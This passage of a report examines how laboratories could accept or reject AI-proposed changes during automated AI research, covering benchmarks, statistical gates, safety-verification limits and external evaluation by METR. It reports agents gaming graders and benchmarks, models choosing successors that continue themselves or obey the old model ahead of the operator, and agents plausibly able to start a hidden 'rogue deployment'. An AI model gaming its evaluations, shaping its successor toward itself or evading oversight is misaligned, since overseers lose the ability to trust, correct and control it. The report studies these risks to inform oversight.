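Of these systems, AI4AI-Bench most strictly separates the agent's own testing from the final evaluation. An agent has four hours on one GPU to improve the training algorithm in a research project, and it can check its ideas with a quick approximate test. It then submits only its code, which the evaluators run from scratch for up to 12 hours and score with a test the agent could never run. They run the original code in the same way, so that any difference in score comes from the agent's changes. On some tasks the quick test and the final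 test draw on the same data, so not every example in the final test is new.

Chi and colleagues scored all ten tasks on a scale where 0.1 is the original algorithm and 1.0 is a perfect result. Agents had four hours to test their ideas, and their average score over 290 attempts was 0.166. In 124 attempts (43%), they scored below 0.1, meaning they submitted something worse than the original or nothing usable.

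Nearly all the failures were on tasks with a long training run. Two of the tasks, combining finished models and removing weights from one, need no such run, so the agent could test its whole method within the four hours. Only three of the 58 attempts on those tasks scored below the original code, compared with 121 of 232 on the eight tasks with a training run. In one of those eight, the original code trains a model that picks the better of two answers 74.9% of the time, while one agent's version scored 38.3%, worse than guessing. The two groups of tasks also differ in other ways, including how much room the original code left for improvement, but the pattern suggests that the quick tests did not reliably predict the results of full training.

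A high score also doesn't always mean a better training algorithm. Several agents got perfect results on a puzzle task by replacing trial-and-error learning with imitation of computed best moves. That is sensible for a puzzle a program can solve, but it can't train a model on problems without known answers, which a self-improving system needs to do.

### The loops side by side

| Loop | What changes | Evaluator | Rule | Share accepted | Who can overrule |
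|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | A small model's training code | Validation loss after five minutes, visible | Keep if lower | 20 of about 700 | The user, who decides what to apply elsewhere |
| AIDE² | A research agent's code | Private grade, hidden from the working agent but not the outer one | Keep if highest so far | 7 of 99 (repeats: 2 and 4) | Nobody during the run |
| Anthropic's automated researchers | Training methods | PGR on a test set, visible without limit | Each agent decides | No fixed gate | The researchers, who look for gaming and test on other data |
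| A-Evolve | Search instructions and recommended settings | Internal score and public leaderboard, both visible | Leaderboard takes priority, with a threshold set by the noise | None of 32 runs changed the base code | Nobody during the run, but an agent can't edit the basic rules |
| PostTrainBench | A small model's weights | Target benchmark, visible | The agent submits one model | Top agent: 12 flags in 84 runs | A language-model judge |
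| AI4AI-Bench | A project's training code | Fresh run and hidden test | Compare with the original code | 166 of 290 matched or beat the original | Nobody, since the evaluator is fixed |

The shares are not directly comparable because Autoresearch counts every experiment, while AI4AI-Bench counts only what an agent chose to submit after its own trials. Of the six, only A-Evolve adjusts its threshold for noise, and none uses a sequential test like PACE or TRUST.

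### From small models to larger ones

Testing changes on a small model saves much computation, but an improvement must also hold on the larger model that people want to use. Karpathy expects leading laboratories to have agents tune small models and "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". This is a staged acceptance test like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, except that each stage tests a different model.

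The 11% speed-up from autoresearch is the clearest success, although the larger model had only twice as many layers and was still small. AIDE²'s gains carried over to stronger language models better on ALE-Bench than on MLE-Bench. On ALE-Bench, the final agent scored 1858 running on Gemini 3 Flash with a larger budget, while the starting agent scored 1796 running on the much stronger Claude Fable 5. On MLE-Bench the gains were smaller, and with Fable 5 the final agent did not beat the starting one by more than the noise.

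Wen and colleagues had less success when they moved one of their agents' best methods, with a PGR of 0.78, from a four-billion-parameter model to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training systems. The improvement of 0.5 points was within the noise. The method works only if the larger model starts with clear preferences between answers, and on the new data those preferences were too weak. The team suspects that the way they asked the model for its preferences was too simple, so the problem may be how they transferred the method rather than the method itself.

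Larger models also make the gate's measurements less reliable. Autoresearch can repeat a five-minute run many times, but Shi and colleagues' training runs took weeks on many GPUs, so they could not average away the noise by running each candidate several times. They also applied A-Evolve to models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters. Those runs finished, but there was no human result to compare them with, so it is unknown whether the accepted changes helped.

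Testing ideas on small models first also causes false rejections that later stages can't correct. Wen and colleagues found that ideas based on reinforcement learning mostly failed on their small models, and suggest that the same ideas might work on more capable ones. These ideas would never reach the more capable models if the gate promoted only what worked on a small one.

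## Whether these gates could govern automated AI research at scale

A laboratory that handed its research over to AI agents would have to accept or reject thousands of changes to its most important models. Most of the gates described so far were used on small models, or on the code around a fixed model, where a trial takes minutes or costs a few dollars. A trial on one of the largest models costs far more, and the remaining gains are often smaller.

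### The price of detecting a small gain

When two versions answer the same test cases, the number of cases a gate needs depends on the true gain *g* and on *d*, the share of cases that exactly one version gets right:

cases ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × *d* / *g*²

If the candidate and the current model disagree on 10% of test cases, a gate needs about 6,200 cases to have an 80% chance of accepting a candidate that is one percentage point better and a 5% chance of accepting one that is equally good. Detecting a gain of a tenth of a point at the same rate of disagreement takes 100 times as many cases.

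That is enough when the candidate is a finished model. But if the candidate is a new training method, which the laboratory will use again, luck in training also matters. Two runs of the same method with different random seeds produce models with different scores, and testing those models on more cases does not remove the difference. The right-hand column of the table assumes that scores from repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

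| True gain | Paired test cases | Training runs of each method |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 250 | 1 |
| 1 point | 6,200 | 4 |
| 0.5 points | 25,000 | 13 |
| 0.1 points | 620,000 | 310 |

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so at this level of disagreement it can reliably detect gains of about 3.5 points or more. Detecting a gain of a tenth of a point would take a much larger test. At a dollar per attempt, it would cost roughly $1.2 million, because both versions have to attempt every task. Repeating the training is even less practical, since no laboratory will train a frontier model 620 times to detect a gain that small.

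Testing changes in batches takes fewer cases. Ten changes worth a tenth of a point each add up to one point, which takes 6,200 cases to detect, compared with 6.2 million for ten separate tests. But a batch can hide a bad change. Nine changes that each add 0.2 points and one that subtracts 0.8 also add up to one point, so the gate would accept all ten. Some combinations need testing anyway, because the changes behind the sycophantic GPT-4o update had each looked beneficial separately.

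Testing changes on small models offers a larger saving. Researchers can train models of several sizes with and without a change, measure how much computing power the change saves at each size, and extend the trend to the size they want. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic has called such gains "compute multipliers". A multiplier of 1.25 means the old method would need 1.25 times as much computing power to produce an equally good model.

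Suppose the full run uses 10,000 units of compute, and a change has multipliers of 1.30, 1.25 and 1.20 in runs that use 1, 10 and 100 units. Extending the trend gives 1.10 at full size. The six small runs, one with the change and one without it at each size, use about 2% as much compute as one full run. But if each measured multiplier has a standard error of 0.03, the 95% interval at full size is 0.97 to 1.23, so the change might still do harm there. Doing each small run four times narrows the interval to between 1.04 and 1.16 and takes about 9% of the compute of a full run.

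Scaling curves can therefore deal with much of the noise, but they cannot show that the trend continues in a straight line. A gate that uses them will also still reject changes that help only large models. A laboratory could use the curves to filter individual changes, then test the changes that pass in batches at full size.

Even a well-funded test loses its value once the incumbent solves nearly all of it. If the incumbent scores 99%, its successor can gain at most one percentage point. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

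### Scrivens's impossibility result

A laboratory that could afford every test might still run into a mathematical limit. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers a gate that sorts proposed changes into safe and unsafe ones over an endless run. At step *n*, the gate accepts an unsafe change with probability *f*ₙ and a safe one with probability *a*ₙ. Scrivens wants two things from it:

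- the *f*ₙ add up to a finite total, which leaves some chance that the system never accepts an unsafe change
- the *a*ₙ add up to infinity, so that the system never stops accepting safe changes

The first condition forces the false acceptance rate towards zero. The trouble is that safe and unsafe changes overlap in whatever the gate measures, so a threshold that excludes nearly all the unsafe changes excludes most of the safe ones too. Scrivens's core inequality puts a limit on how many safe changes can get through:

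*a*ₙ ≤ *C* × *f*ₙ^β, with β less than 1

*C* and β depend on how well the gate can distinguish the two kinds of change. If *f*ₙ falls as 1/*n*² and β is 0.75, then *a*ₙ must fall at least as fast as 1/*n*^1.5, so its sum is finite and the system eventually stops improving. The proof covers every false acceptance rate that falls as a power of *n* fast enough to meet the first condition. It doesn't cover some slower schedules, but a separate limit for runs of finite length still applies to them.

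For *N* steps with a total error budget *B*, the acceptance rates for safe changes add up to at most

*N* × Φ(Φ⁻¹(*B*/*N*) + Δ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Δ is the distance between the average safe change and the average unsafe change, in standard deviations. With Δ at 1, a gate with a 5% false acceptance rate can accept 26% of safe changes. If the rate must be one in a million, it can accept only 0.009%. Over a million steps with *B* = 1, the gate would accept about 87 changes even if every proposal were safe. Scrivens compares this with about 500,000 for a verifier, a gate that proves changes safe and is assumed to accept half of the safe ones.

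### Fresh evidence changes the answer

The figure of 87 assumes that Δ stays at 1 for every decision. Scrivens points out that combining several classifiers does not help, because the combination is still a classifier working on the same evidence. But new evidence can raise Δ. If each independent measurement separates safe from unsafe changes by one standard deviation, the average of 23 measurements separates them by √23, or about 4.8, of its own standard deviations. With Δ at 4.8, the same formula gives more than 500,000 accepted changes, so 23 measurements per decision close the whole gap.

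The same reasoning applies to a run with no fixed end. Suppose a gate divides its error budget so that the share for test *t* shrinks roughly as 1/*t*², as in the whole-run budgets described earlier. The evidence required then grows as *t*², but each winning case multiplies the evidence, so the number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of *t*. If half the candidate's wealth is bet on each case, it needs 25 straight wins to pass the thirtieth test and 76 to pass the millionth. To detect a one-point gain when the two models disagree on 10% of cases, a fixed-size test needs about 69,000 cases at the error rate for the millionth decision, 11 times as many as at a 5% error rate.

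Scrivens's theorem is still correct, but it allows conditions to vary during the run only if the difference between safe and unsafe changes stays below a fixed limit. A gate that keeps enlarging its tests exceeds any such limit, so the theorem does not cover it. Wu and colleagues' proof about whole-run budgets depends on a similar limit.

The supply of fresh cases may still impose a limit in practice, since a million tests of this kind would use more than 60 billion cases if none were repeated. Scrivens's pessimism is justified for flaws that more cases of the same kind do not reveal. If an unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one on everything the evaluator can ask, Δ is zero however large the test is.

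### How little the verifier covers

Scrivens's alternative starts from a version already known to be safe. For a simulated robot that must avoid obstacles, the verifier measures *m*, the smallest distance between the robot's path and any obstacle. It also needs *L*, the most the path can shift per unit of change in the controller's parameters. Any new controller whose parameters are within a distance *m*/*L* of the old one's must also miss the obstacles. The gate accepts every change inside this "ball" and rejects every change outside it, without running the new controller.

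The ball can be very small. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tests a controller with 240 parameters, for which *m* is 0.326 and *L* is about 44.6, so the radius is 0.0073. The random changes used to test ordinary classifiers on the same controller were typically about 0.155 long, 21 times the radius, so the verifier would have rejected practically all of them. It accepted all 500 changes tested at one-thirtieth of that size. Moving further requires checking a new starting point and drawing a new ball around it.

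The same experiments also support the reply about fresh evidence. Most of the 18 classifiers judged a controller from its parameters without running it, and none of the 18 met both of Scrivens's conditions. One ended up rejecting every change, and the others kept accepting unsafe ones. When Scrivens let three other gates run full simulations, two accepted no unsafe changes, although each check took about 2,000 times as long as the verifier's.

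For networks with up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens derives *L* mathematically, so the guarantee is proven. For language models, *L* is an estimate with a safety factor, and the guarantee fails if the estimate is too low. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, the verifier accepted 79% of 200 fine-tuning steps, and no check found a violation.

It also covers only the definition of safety that someone has written down. In an experiment with GPT-2, a change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. Only 8 of 100 changes outside the ball broke this rule, so most of the changes the ball excluded were safe by this definition. With Qwen, a stricter set of 50 prompts caught 20 violations that a simpler check had missed. A proof that a coding agent's weights have moved only slightly would not show that the agent still checks security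 certificates. The method also does not show that a successor is better.

### Goals without a reliable score

Both the statistical gates and the verifier need a definition of success that a program can check. Much of AI research, including choosing what to study, has no such definition. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can make that choice for AI safety research.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, the researchers agreed with one another about 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% among the revised judgements they held with strong confidence. The final test keeps 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differ by at least two points, and the estimated human agreement on these pairs is 77%.

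The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' preference 60% of the time, give or take about 10 points, so it may have done little better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents. Progress on benchmarks with right answers has evidently not brought the same progress in matching experts' preferences.

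Fable 5 matched the experts more often, 69% of the time, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. It must therefore have matched them on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but they most resemble a gate's decision, since a candidate and an incumbent are usually two attempts at the same thing. Baig and colleagues suspect that models give too much weight to how well a proposal fits the question.

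Suppose a gate used such a judge, and one proposal in 20 were better than the current plan and the rest were worse. If the judge were right 60% of the time, about 93% of the proposals it accepted would be worse than the current plan. At the human rate of 77%, the figure would still be 85%, so people also need more than one quick judgement to run a research programme.

The test may account for some of the models' poor performance. One commenter on the *TASTE* announcement estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and could not search the web. The benchmark also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research will succeed.

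A more practical reply is to run a small experiment. In *rTaste* (2026), agents read a recent paper, proposed five inexpensive experiments each, and ran them all. Their forecasts beat a simple base rate, but they were worse at judging their own proposals, and there was no evidence that their preferred proposal was better than the first one they wrote. When experiments are this small, the decision can wait for the results. But there is no quick experiment for questions such as how a more capable future model might deceive its evaluators.

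Model judges also have faults that a designer can correct. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) reports that swapping the order of two options changes many models' answers. It therefore presents every question in both orders and counts an answer as correct only if the model is right both times. A gate could likewise discard any preference that changes with the order.

The same difficulty affects finished models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index of benchmark scores. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as highly intelligent but poor at working out what users want, and good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly.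 Most of the user reactions he collected were negative. They are not a controlled measurement, but they describe the kind of model that a gate built on AI graders would be expected to accept.

### Models that configure their own successors

If agents do most of the research, a laboratory may be tempted to let the current model decide on its replacement. *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) examines what models choose when they control how a successor turns out.

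Researchers trained five open-weight models on 1,200 short dialogues at a time. Each set gave a different account of what "I" refers to: the model's weights, the running process, the model family, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues expressed no wishes or values. Each trained model then read a scenario in which it had built a more capable successor on its operator's instructions and would be retired, with a backup kept. The model could make the successor a continuation of itself, make the successor obey the old model and its backup ahead of the operator, or make the successor follow the operator.

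| What "I" refers to | Continuation of the model | Obeys the old model first | Follows the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Weights | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| Running process | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| Model family | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |

The shift is largest where the model identifies with something its successor could share, such as a model family or a goal. A successor has different weights and runs as a different process. In another scenario, the models prepared training data about identity for their successor, and in 67–88% of responses they increased the share that taught their own view of themselves.

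The models without extra training were less neutral than they appear in the table. In scenarios about whether a successor should have the current model's preferences or different ones, they chose the current preferences in 98% of responses.

These results show that a short course of training on harmless-looking statements can change whom a model chooses to put in charge, and no test of coding or mathematics would reveal that change. An incumbent with such a preference could bias a gate by favouring candidates that resemble it. However, the evidence comes from multiple-choice answers to invented situations. No model had tools or access to a real training run, so the results do not show that an agent would sabotage a real successor. Hao and Ho also trained each variant only once.

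### An evaluator outside the loop

A separate evaluator therefore needs its own test data, a judge that does not descend from the incumbent, and the authority to stop a replacement, as well as a test that agents cannot edit. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. Agents that could do this should not control the rule that admits their successors.

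Outside testing has already led to changes in a candidate model before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of whether the model would help with biological misuse. SecureBio gained access on 26 October and reported four days later that an early variant rarely refused requests for help with evading screening when OpenAI's separate filters were off. OpenAI then supplied a new variant that refused every such request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the flaw was limited to one layer of protection.

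An outside evaluator can spend three weeks on a major release but not on every change that an agent proposes. It would have to check samples of the routine decisions and fully examine only the most important versions. In automated research, those include models used inside the company, because a model that writes the next training code affects its successors as soon as it is in use, which may be long before its public release.

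### How laboratories decide now

Public documents from 2026 contain more information about whether companies considered their models safe enough than about how they compared them with previous models. A system card describes the tests of a model at its release, and a safety framework lists thresholds at which a model needs further precautions. Neither works like a greedy gate, because a new model can beat the old one on every benchmark and still need stronger safeguards before release. People make the final decision by weighing the test results together with other evidence.

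Anthropic's framework contains a threshold for automated research. As Cotra summarises the version in force since July 2026, the threshold requires that capabilities are improving, or are about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work, and that the acceleration plausibly comes from AI rather than from more computing power or other inputs. The threshold applies to the whole company rather than to one candidate, so comparing a new model with the incumbent cannot settle whether the company has crossed it.

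The evidence for such judgements has been thin. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and a survey of how staff used the models. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's objections to the survey included the small sample and the framing of the questions.

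In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, and that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2, so any decision that depends on the difference has to be settled by deciding who bears the burden of proof.

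### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR also spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team studied internal performance data, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

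The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a recent system card for a Claude Haiku model put it at about 1.7, and that adding newer internal models raised it to about 1.9. The public can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

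Working out what caused a gain is even harder. *Over eight months of progress in two* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation of the jump in capability with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. The company interviewed the people responsible and concluded that they made the advances without significant help from AI. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was least able to substantiate in public. A gate that rewards agents for a model's progress would also require separating the agents' contribution from everyone else's.

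Chan and Huamani (2026) also report, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR saw no bottleneck to progress in computing power or data. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described signs that it might soon. People therefore still make the most consequential acceptance decisions, but they have a growing amount of AI-produced work to judge.

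Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how fast that work may be growing. If software improvements have to arrive two to three times as fast to double overall progress, and if researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. She raises the estimate to roughly ten times because ideas get harder to find. The model is very simple, and she calls the result very uncertain. But if it is even roughly right, agents can produce candidates much faster than a laboratory's experimental hardware can test them, which leaves less evidence for each decision and more chances for a candidate to win by luck.

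Outside assessment also has to keep up with the research. Anthropic was progressing at twice its earlier pace, so METR's 11-week study spanned about 22 weeks' worth of progress at the old rate. Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing external evaluators permanently inside the leading labs, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman supports giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. That would shorten the delay. However, evaluators who are allowed to see everything but publish little can reassure only people who already trust them.
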